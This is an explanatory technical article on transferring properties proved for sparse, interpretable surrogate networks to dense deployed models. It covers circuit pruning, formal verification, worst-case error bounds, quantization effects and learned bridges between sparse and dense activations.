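# Transferring guarantees from sparse interpretable surrogate models to deployed dense models

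## Sparse surrogates, dense models and what counts as a guarantee

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The multipliers, called weights, are learned during training. The networks that companies deploy are dense, meaning that almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit in a layer depends on nearly every unit in the layer before. Dense models run fast on current hardware, but it is hard to work out what they compute, and programs for proving facts about them work only on small ones.

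A surrogate is a second network that researchers study in place of the dense model because it is easier to read or verify. With a sparse surrogate, they aim to establish some property of a network with few connections, then carry the result over to the dense network that people use. Much of the work comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

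### Transformers and two kinds of sparsity

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer adds to. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. It compares a "query" at one position with "keys" at that position and earlier ones, then adds a weighted average of the "values" at those positions to the stream, with more weight where the key matches the query better. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of the result back. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible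 next token.

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are the values it computes on a particular input. Either can be sparse. Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are nonzero on any one input, though each neuron may still have all its connections.

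Dense models have neither, and their neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a dense network approximates a much larger, untangled sparse one by packing several concepts into the same neurons. If so, training a network that has to be sparse might produce the untangled version directly.

### What weight-sparse training produced

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also made the activations mildly sparse, with about 1 in 4 nonzero.

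To find out whether the results were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues looked for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. Each part, or node, is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads a number from the residual stream or adds one to it. Each connection, or edge, is one nonzero weight. They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

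Pruning then isolates the circuit for a task. The program attaches a switch to every node. Turning a switch off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text, at every position and on every input. This is called mean ablation, and it stops the node from transmitting anything about the current input while still giving later layers a typical value. An optimiser adjusts the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. Because a switch jumps between off and on, it has no useful slope, so the optimiser uses a smooth approximation. Finally, the program searches for the smallest number of nodes that meets a fixed error target. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone, and performance on the task collapsed.

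Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same loss on the training text. The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer produces two signals, one that is positive on either kind of opening quote and one whose sign depends on which kind it is. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to locate the opening quote and the second to carry its type to the end of the string. Circuits for other tasks were more complicated. The one for counting nested brackets runs through only 6 channels, but those have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

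The size result has mostly held up. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) retrained such models on short English stories and found that the sparse ones had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of them did. But how a model is made sparse matters. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then retrained it to recover accuracy. The weights became more modular, but at equal fidelity the circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. The dense model's circuits averaged 15% of nodes. Sparse weights alone are therefore not evidence of a simpler computation. Zhang's models were also far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest ones, which may account for part of the difference in results.

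### The price

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as a dense model of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and randomly scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think some of it would remain. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

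So nobody deploys the readable, sparse model. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes two ways forward, which are to develop more efficient training methods or to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Developers could still deploy the sparse model itself where a small or inefficient network is good enough.

### How much of a sparse model people can describe

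A small circuit covers only one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined what share of individual weights have a short description that works on all kinds of text. To test a weight, they set it to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to identify those places. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model affects predictions at the words "import" and "from".

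A description passes if restoring the weight only at the positions it picks out recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The description must also pick out no more than half of all positions, since otherwise one that picked out every position would pass. The stricter version of the test repeats the scoring on ten separate samples of unseen text.

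| Model | Weights passing one check on unseen text | Weights passing reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the looser figures, 17 to 35% against 5 to 9%. The ranking looks solid because it held for every threshold and every description-writing model they tried. The absolute rates are much less certain, and changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which model wrote the descriptions. These descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Even on the generous count, most nonzero weights in the sparse models have no description yet.

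Sparse activations can also make individual neurons easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell texts that activate the neuron from texts that do not 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

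### What a verifier proves

None of these results is a proof. A proof about a network needs a domain, which is the set of inputs the guarantee covers, and a property that the outputs should have on all of it. In image classification, the domain is often every image within some small distance of a given one, and the property is that the label stays the same. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions, under which a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A sound verifier may still answer "unknown".

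A network with two neurons can illustrate this. It takes a single number x, and its neurons compute h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x). The output, f(x) = 1.5 − h1 − h2, is the correct answer's score minus the next-highest score. The domain is every x from −1 to 1, and the property is that f(x) stays above zero.

Testing a thousand values of x would find no failure, but it would not cover the values in between. A verifier works with ranges. On this domain, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1, so f(x) must lie between −0.5 and 1.5. This range is an over-approximation. It contains every value the network can produce and some that it cannot, because the two neurons are never both at 1. Since the range includes negative values, the verifier must return "unknown", although the property is true.

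We can now split the domain at zero. For x from 0 to 1, h2 is 0 and f(x) is at least 0.5. The same argument covers the other half with the neurons swapped, so the property holds on the whole domain with a margin of 0.5. At x = 2 the output is −0.5 and the property fails, but this does not contradict the proof because 2 lies outside the domain.

Serious verifiers refine this method. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, carries linear bounds through the layers instead of the constant bounds used in the example, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that each problem consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which reflects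 how much the field values soundness.

The report's vision-transformer benchmark contains two networks, with two and three layers. Its proposers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Both networks classify small images with about 60% accuracy, and the task is to show that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255. Commercial language models are vastly larger, which is why proving something about a smaller or sparser stand-in is appealing.

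Even without a surrogate, the network in a proof differs from the network in use, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while deployed networks round. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only such rounding triggers, and every verifier they tested missed it. The verified and deployed networks in that case had the same weights, whereas a surrogate's weights are entirely different from the deployed model's.

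### How the two models can be related

A sparse model can be related to a dense one in several ways. In the loosest, the two are trained independently, perhaps on the same data. Gao and colleagues compared mostly such pairs and found that their sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens. The correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts.

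Researchers can also couple the sparse and dense models during training. Gao and colleagues did this in a preliminary experiment with bridges, learned maps that convert one model's activations into the other's and back.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Zhang used it to repair some of the pruned vision transformers, with the dense original as the teacher. The teacher can also be sparse. Korznikov and colleagues distilled a sparse MLP into a dense one and found that each dense neuron had become a mixture of about 150 sparse ones.

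A surrogate can instead be built from the dense model's own weights, most simply by pruning them. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) rewrites the trained weight matrices as products of sparse matrices.

Finally, one can keep most of the dense model and replace part of it with a substitute layer. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder imitates a layer's mapping from input to output, also using only a few features at a time.

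### Proofs, measurements and readings

People use the word "guarantee" loosely, for claims of quite different strength. A proof about the quote-closing model would establish that the matching quote gets the higher score for every string in some stated domain. Gao and colleagues instead measure the circuit's average error on sampled prompts and show that the circuit alone keeps it below a target. The error could still be large on some of those prompts, and the result holds only for prompts like those in the sample.

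They also interpret the circuit's nodes, describing one as a "quote detector" and another as distinguishing the two kinds of quote. Such interpretations can be wrong even when the measurements are right. For example, Drori found a node that tracks the gender of a name in the pruned circuit but not in the full model it came from. Sheng and Fu (2026) argue in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that performing a task well does not single out one circuit to interpret. They extracted circuits for the same tasks from dense and weight-sparse versions of one transformer, and the overlap in connections was sometimes close to chance.

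A good interpretation of a circuit can still be useful by predicting new behavior. Gao and colleagues saw from the bracket-counting circuit that the model averages its count of open brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model produce the wrong closing bracket, and it did. The same kind of prompt also caused the error in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had analyzed. This result is encouraging, but it covers only a few models and one kind of prompt. It is far from a guarantee, and it leaves open what a proof, a measurement or an interpretation of a sparse model lets anyone conclude about a dense one.

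## What must hold for a property to carry over

A proof about a sparse surrogate applies only to the surrogate. Extending it to the dense model also requires a bound on how far the two models' outputs can differ on any input in the proof's domain. The property then carries over if it would still hold after the surrogate's outputs changed by as much as the bound allows.

### Error and margin

Suppose both models score the same list of possible answers. Let ε be the worst-case approximation error, so that on every input in the domain the dense model's score for each answer lies within ε of the surrogate's. Suppose also that the surrogate's top answer, A, leads every other answer by at least m. At worst, the dense model scores A lower by ε and some rival B higher by ε, which gives

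dense lead of A over B ≥ (surrogate score of A − ε) − (surrogate score of B + ε) ≥ m − 2ε.

If each of the dense model's scores is within ε of the surrogate's, and the surrogate's top answer leads the runner-up by m, the dense model gives the same answer whenever m is greater than 2ε. Suppose the surrogate scores A at 3.0 and B at 1.8, a lead of 1.2. With ε = 0.5, the dense model's scores are at least 2.5 for A and at most 2.3 for B, so A still wins. With ε = 0.7, they could be 2.3 for A and 2.5 for B, so the bound no longer rules out a win for B.

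Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, define two kinds of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε on all of them, and top-1 equivalent if they always rank the same answer first. ε-equivalence implies top-1 equivalence if the margin is large enough relative to ε on every input. Deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every pair of networks.

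The factor of 2 arises because two scores can move in opposite directions. If we can bound the error in the difference between the scores directly, the error counts only once. The two-neuron network in the previous section computes such a difference, and its output is at least 0.5 on its domain. Any dense network whose output stays within 0.4 of that output across the domain therefore has an output of at least 0.1. Bounding the difference directly can matter a lot for language models, because adding the same number to every score leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The ε between two models can therefore be large even when their probabilities are identical.

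Sometimes only one direction of error matters. If the property is that a quantity stays below a limit, for example, only underestimates by the surrogate can break it. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) study neural networks that stand in for the equations of an electricity grid. They define the worst-case error as the maximum, over all allowed inputs, of the true value minus the surrogate's prediction, and treat overestimates as a separate problem. They also restrict the maximum to inputs that the surrogate predicts to be feasible, because nobody would rely on it elsewhere. Similarly, a transfer argument needs an error bound only on the inputs it covers.

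### How error grows with depth

One way to get ε is to compare the models layer by layer. Let e(l) be the largest distance between the two models' activations entering layer l. This assumes the activations are comparable, which for separately trained models requires a learned map between them. Let δ be the largest possible difference between the outputs of the two versions of a layer when they receive the same input.

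The error leaving the layer has two sources. The dense layer receives an input that is off by up to e(l), which shifts its output by at most L times as much. The surrogate's layer also computes a slightly different function, which adds up to δ. Together these give

e(l+1) ≤ L·e(l) + δ.

The Lipschitz bound L limits how much a function can stretch distances. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) defines a function as having Lipschitz bound L if its outputs for any two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs. For multiplication by a matrix, the smallest such L is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length.

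If the models start from identical inputs, the error after n layers is at most δ·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). With δ = 0.01 and 24 layers, small changes in L make an enormous difference:

| L | Bound on the error after 24 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.1 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 337 |
| 2 | about 168,000 |

Even the third row allows too much error for the earlier example. If an error of 0.89 reached the scores unchanged, only a lead of more than 1.78 would be safe. A transformer is also unlikely to match the first row, because each layer adds its result to the residual stream. An error already in the stream passes through at full size, and the layer's response to that error is added to it. If the added part has Lipschitz bound K, the usual bound for the whole layer is 1 + K. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* that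 the resulting bound for the network grows with depth as a product over its layers.

### Why the bounds are loose

Multiplying the layers' constants amounts to assuming that every layer stretches the error in its worst direction and that these directions line up, which they usually do not. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has L = 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged. For twelve such pairs, the product bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million, although the network still returns its input. With an error of 0.01 at each layer, the recurrence gives the same 168,000 as in the table, but the true total cannot exceed 0.36.

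Real networks have the same problem. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with a lower bound, the steepest slope found at sampled inputs. For a small classifier with two-dimensional inputs, the lower bound was 136 and the product bound was 389. A search over a million points put the true value near 144. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Khromov and Singh argue, plausibly, that the true value lies near the lower bound. But a proof cannot rely on the lower bound, because the network may be steeper at an input nobody sampled, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

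Training can keep L small, but it lowers accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues held a transformer with 145 million parameters to a total Lipschitz bound below 10, and it reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. When they loosened the constraint enough to match the baseline's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. That bound is almost unrelated to how the model behaves in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the loosened model's largest activation was 160, while the baseline's was 148,480.

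Measurements of error growth are much more encouraging. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, rounded the weights of Qwen3 models to 3 bits, a memory-saving technique called quantization, and compared each rounded model with its original. They fitted a recurrence of the same form as the one above, with the error measured relative to the size of the activations. In the smaller models, the middle layers kept amplifying the error they inherited. In the larger ones, up to 14 billion parameters, most layers passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly, apart from isolated peaks. By the later layers, nearly all of the error came from earlier layers.

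*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which injected faults into language models as they ran, found that later computation often corrects a fault in an early or middle layer. This behavior was observed in trained models on ordinary text and does not follow from the architecture. *Echo* (2026), which studies rounding errors in communication between chips, constructs a network that amplifies small errors to show that no bound independent of depth can hold without further assumptions. A guarantee therefore requires either a proof that the dense model at hand does not amplify errors in this way or acceptance of an enormous bound that depends on depth.

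### Average error and worst-case error

Researchers usually report an average measure of how well a surrogate matches a dense model. For language models, the common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the dense model's probability to the surrogate's for each possible token, averaged using the dense model's probabilities as weights. It is zero when the two agree exactly.

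Two models can disagree seriously on some inputs even when their mean divergence is only 0.01. For example, they could agree perfectly on 99% of inputs and have a divergence of 1 on the remaining 1%. A divergence of 1 could mean that the dense model is certain of a token to which the surrogate gives 37%, with the other 63% on a different token. The mean does limit how common such cases are, since no more than 1% of inputs can have a divergence of 1 or more. But it does not limit how severe they are or show where they occur, and they could all be inside the domain of the proof.

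The divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token position. Because the ratio above has the dense model's probabilities in the numerator, each average must be over text that the dense model writes. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token, a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 5. Human-written text is not a substitute, because the dense model's own text may lead to contexts where the two models disagree more.

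Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event differs between the two models by at most the square root of half the total divergence. For a single token with a divergence of 0.01, that is about 7 percentage points. At the same divergence per token, the bound reaches 100 points at 200 tokens and no longer constrains anything.

When each model continues from its own earlier output, an early difference also affects everything after it. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) bounds this effect with products of slopes across generation steps, much like the product over layers. The bound can grow exponentially with the length of the reasoning, but in the trained transformers the amplification shrank over successive steps. The paper estimates the slopes by taking the largest value in a dataset, so these are also measurements, not worst-case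 values.

Guarantees about rare events are the hardest to transfer. Suppose the surrogate produces some harmful output with probability one in a million, and the divergence between the models' outputs is 0.01. If the divergence averages over the dense model's outputs, the dense model could produce the harmful output with a probability of about 0.16%, some 1,600 times as often as the surrogate. If we swap the models' roles and average over the surrogate's outputs, that probability could be about 1%. The surrogate almost never produces the harmful output, so that output barely affects the average.

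Averaging the error over more samples estimates its mean more precisely but does not establish its maximum. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can bound how often the error exceeds a given level on inputs like those in the sample. Such a bound is useful for some properties but insufficient for others.

### What different properties need

How much closeness a transfer needs depends on the property. In this table, ε is again the worst-case error in any one score.

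| Property wanted of the dense model | What to show for the surrogate | What to know about the error |
|---|---|---|
| A score stays below c | It stays below c − ε | The dense score never exceeds the surrogate's by more than ε on the domain |
| The answer is the same for every input in a neighbourhood | That answer leads by more than 2ε throughout | Every score is within ε throughout the neighbourhood, not just at its centre |
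| An event has probability at most p | Its probability is well below p | The probability that the models differ is also well below p, or the ratio of their probabilities has a known limit |
| The model reaches its answer in a particular way | The surrogate reaches it that way | The internal computations correspond, which no bound on outputs can establish |

Measurements on ordinary data are most misleading for robustness. Robustness depends on how a model behaves at points near the test inputs, including points an attacker would choose, but a test set contains only the inputs themselves. Two models can therefore agree on the test set and differ sharply nearby. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers that both reached about 45% accuracy on ordinary images. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, and the first kept its accuracy much longer as deliberate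 perturbations grew. If the first were a surrogate for the second, equal accuracy would be a poor reason to expect equal robustness.

The last row of the table, unlike the others, is a claim about mechanism. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, so even ε = 0 would not show that the dense model uses the surrogate's mechanism.

### Counterexamples

A failure found in the surrogate is much easier to use than a proof that the surrogate has none. If an analyst finds an input on which the surrogate violates the property, they can run the dense model on it. If the dense model fails too, they have shown that it lacks the property, without needing to know ε. Gao and colleagues found that long lists confuse their sparse model's bracket counting, then confirmed the same failure by running dense models on such lists.

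If the dense model handles the input correctly, the analyst has wasted one run of the model. Some false alarms are inevitable when the surrogate fails only narrowly. If the surrogate scores the wrong answer more than 2ε above the right one, the margin argument applies in reverse, and the dense model must fail too.

If a verifier proves that the surrogate has no counterexamples, that result carries over to the dense model only through the error bound. No single input can confirm it on the dense model, and trying many inputs only repeats ordinary testing. A surrogate with no proven ε can still help find faults in the dense model, because any counterexample it produces can be tried there directly, but it cannot certify that the dense model is free of faults.

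### When two models are close but the margin is small

Quantization is a good test of these conditions because the original and quantized models are nearly identical, with the same architecture and weights that differ only by rounding. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) examines how often a robustness result for a network with exact arithmetic also holds for its quantized version.

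Giacobbe and colleagues show that more bits do not always bring a quantized network's behaviour closer to the original's. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two, and to 3/8 with three. If the network's decision changes at 0.3, the two-digit rounding falls below that threshold, while the exact value and the other two roundings fall above it. They built a seven-neuron network on this principle. Around one input, an attacker can change the answer of the version with two fractional digits, but not of the versions with one or three.

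They then trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 890 neurons and checked it with exact methods on 244 images, allowing each pixel to change by one or two grey levels. The second column gives the share of images for which the original network was robust but the quantized one was not. The third gives the share of attacks on the original network that failed on the quantized one.

| Bits | Robustness did not carry over | Attacks that did not carry over |
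|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 8% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 20% |

A plain accuracy test would have revealed most of the failures at 6 bits, because that network misclassified about 27% of the images before anyone perturbed them. The 10-bit network was slightly more accurate than the original on these images, but the robustness proof still led to a false conclusion for one of the 244. Some images were also safe at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10. Without a margin, a robustness proof for one precision does not guarantee robustness at another, although the result may well hold there.

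The attacks show the asymmetry described earlier. A fifth of them failed on the network quantized to 10 bits, and running each one was enough to identify the failures.

With ordinary floating-point rounding, the errors are smaller still. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) attacked networks that MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be exact, had certified as robust. Jia and Rinard darkened each image until the verifier only just accepted it, used the verifier to find the weakest point in the neighbourhood, and made tiny random changes to that point until the software running the network gave a wrong answer. The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases, covering 64 images on each of five software implementations.

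Jia and Rinard prove that any continuous network that is robust at some input and does not give the same answer everywhere has inputs where it is robust by an arbitrarily small margin. They fix the answer given at the robust input and measure its smallest lead over the other answers within the neighbourhood of each input. This lead is positive at the robust input and negative where the network gives a different answer. Because it changes continuously, it must also take every value in between, including positive values below any given ε. A guarantee that requires a margin of ε must therefore exclude from its domain the inputs where the margin is smaller.

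CROWN, a less exact verifier that uses over-approximations, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds make it reject cases that have almost no margin, which kept it from being misled here. This was more luck than design, because Jia and Rinard could mislead CROWN too when they were free to choose the weights.

An extra margin fixes the problem only if it exceeds an error bound that has been proved for the implementation in use. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a margin because it looks generous, since a network's designer can multiply its scores until a tiny error becomes a large one. One solution they suggest is to restrict weights and activations to fixed steps, so that possible outputs are more than twice the implementation's error apart, which is the 2ε condition again. Rounding to the nearest possible output then removes the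 error completely.

In a deployed model, even this error can vary. Szász and colleagues point out that the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In the rounding example from the previous section, moving the 1 to the end changes the result from 0 to 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next, so a bound for the deployed model has to cover every order that can occur.

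### Shifting the threshold

If we do know the error, we can compensate for it by proving a slightly stronger property of the surrogate. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) do this in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. They want robustness for all inputs at once, which is impossible without restrictions because some inputs always lie next to a boundary between classes. So they require it only where the network is confident. If the probability of the top class exceeds a threshold κ, every sufficiently similar input must get the same class.

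Their difficulty is softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. It involves exponentials, and their verifier handles only functions made of straight pieces. They therefore verify a surrogate that shares all the other layers but replaces softmax with a straight-line approximation. They prove that the real confidence exceeds the approximate one by at most

b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ,

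where n is the number of classes and δ is here the error in approximating the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from which they build softmax.

Any input with real confidence above κ has approximate confidence above κ − b. So if the verifier proves the property for the surrogate at the lower threshold κ − b, the proof covers every input on which the real network's confidence is above κ. The surrogate must also assign the same class as the real network, and Athavale and colleagues prove that it does whenever the surrogate's confidence is above one half.

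The required shift in confidence, b, depends heavily on the number of classes. With δ = 0.005, as in the implementation, b is 0.01 for two classes, so guaranteeing the property at a confidence of 0.80 requires proving it for the surrogate at 0.79. On a network that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75, so a shift of 0.01 is acceptable.

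With ten classes, b is about 0.51. An input on which the real network is 99% confident might have an approximate confidence of only 0.48, which is below the 0.5 the theorem requires. The bound is still correct, but it is too large to be useful. This is an easy case because the surrogate and the original differ in a single known function and a formula gives the error. A sparse model trained separately from the dense one differs from it in every layer, and no such formula exists.

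## Learned bridges between sparse and dense activations

A sparse model trained separately from a dense one organizes its activations differently. Channel 460 of its residual stream might track the type of a quotation mark, while channel 460 of the dense model tracks something unrelated, and the two streams may not even have the same number of channels. Comparing the models layer by layer therefore requires a way to convert one model's activations into the other's. Gao and colleagues learn this conversion with bridges, which they train alongside the sparse model.

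### The parts of a bridge

Gao and colleagues start with a trained dense model, then train a weight-sparse model whose layers are meant to correspond to the dense model's. They place a bridge before each attention sublayer and each MLP sublayer, so a four-layer model has eight bridges.

Each bridge has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts dense activations into sparse ones. It multiplies them by a learned matrix and then applies AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries furthest from zero and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, for example, AbsTopK turns (0.9, −0.1, −1.4, 0.3) into (0.9, 0, −1.4, 0). The decoder is linear and converts sparse activations back into dense ones.

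As Gao and colleagues point out, this makes a bridge a kind of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's residual channels as its features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can use any features that reconstruct the activations well, but a bridge's features must also be the values that the sparse model computes as it processes the text. If the match is good, the sparse model's few connections may explain how the features at one layer produce those at the next.

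### What the training rewards

Write dᵢ for the dense model's activations entering sublayer i, and sᵢ for the sparse model's. Let fᵢ be the encoder and gᵢ the decoder at that point. The first loss term penalises inaccurate conversion in both directions:

conversion loss = Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ].

NMSE is normalised mean squared error, usually the squared error divided by the typical squared size of the target. Dividing by this size stops layers with large activations from dominating the sum.

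The other two terms use hybrid passes, in which one model starts processing the text and the other finishes. Let Dᵢ and Sᵢ be the dense and sparse versions of sublayer i, with n sublayers in all. D_out and S_out turn the final activations into predictions, and y is the dense model's own prediction. The two terms are

dense-to-sparse loss = Σᵢ KL( y, S_out(Sₙ(… Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)) …)) )

sparse-to-dense loss = Σᵢ KL( y, D_out(Dₙ(… Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)) …)) ).

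In the dense-to-sparse passes, the dense model runs as far as sublayer i, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining sublayers. The sparse-to-dense passes work the other way round. The loss terms for both kinds of pass use KL divergence to penalise any departure from what the dense model predicts by itself. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary next-token prediction loss on the training text.

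The squared error and the KL terms penalise different mistakes. Squared error weights every direction in the activations equally, so it may be low even when later layers turn a small error into a wrong prediction. The KL terms penalise that error, but they would not penalise badly distorted activations as long as the prediction came out right.

Gao and colleagues say they would ideally train on every possible mixture of the two models. Each sublayer could come from either model, so n sublayers give 2ⁿ mixtures, which is 256 for a four-layer model and almost 17 million for a twelve-layer one. They train only on passes that switch models once, because the number of such passes grows linearly with depth. They describe this as a first-order approximation to the full set.

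The simplification leaves out the most direct test of whether a sparse sublayer does the same job as its dense counterpart, which is to run the dense model with only that sublayer replaced. This takes two switches, one into the sparse model and one back out. The conversion loss encourages the sublayers to match indirectly, since the sparse one would have to reproduce the dense one's effect if the conversions on either side of it were exact. They are not exact, and no loss term directly limits how their errors combine over several switches.

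### Turning a sparse edit into a dense one

Once the bridges are trained, an analyst can change one channel of the sparse model and work out the corresponding change to the dense model. Suppose the sparse model has a channel for quote type. The analyst runs the sparse model on a prompt with a double-quoted string and on the same prompt with a single-quoted one, then subtracts the channel's value in the double-quoted run from its value in the single-quoted run at every token. If the channel is 1.5 at the double quote and −1.5 at the single quote, the difference there is −3.

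The decoder has a row of weights for each sparse channel, giving that channel's contribution to every dense channel. If the row for quote type were (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), the edit at that token would be −3 times the row, or (−0.6, 0.3, −1.2). The analyst adds the edit to the dense model's activations while the model processes the double-quoted prompt. The edit is first multiplied by a steering strength between 0, which leaves the activations unchanged, and 1, which applies the full difference. Because the decoder is linear, the edit has the same direction whatever the values of the other sparse channels.

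Both models normalise the residual stream before each sublayer, dividing the activations by their root mean square. The bridges convert the stream before this step, but the nodes in Gao and colleagues' circuits are values taken after it. If the dense stream's values are typically ten times as large as the sparse stream's, the decoder learns to multiply by about ten. Normalisation puts the two streams on the same scale, so the decoder's edit would be ten times too big. To correct for this, Gao and colleagues first multiply the decoder's weights by the ratio of the two streams' typical sizes. They average those sizes over a reference dataset, so the correction is only approximate for any particular prompt.

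### Two edits to a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried this on one four-layer dense model, using a different four-layer sparse model for each of two tasks. For each task, they pruned the sparse model to a circuit, then manually chose a node that mattered for it and seemed to encode something recognisable.

The first task was to close a string with the right quotation mark. The sparse model's circuit for this resembled the 12-node one described earlier. They edited the circuit's quote-type channel at the input to the last attention layer. When the prompt contained a string opened with a double quote, the dense model's probability of closing it with a single quote rose steeply as they increased the steering strength.

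For the second task, the model had to predict a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". Gao and colleagues chose a channel at the input to the last MLP that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. They gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and edited the channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had. They describe this as consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation. The dense model may keep the rest of the information in directions this channel does not cover, or the bridge may have translated the channel poorly.

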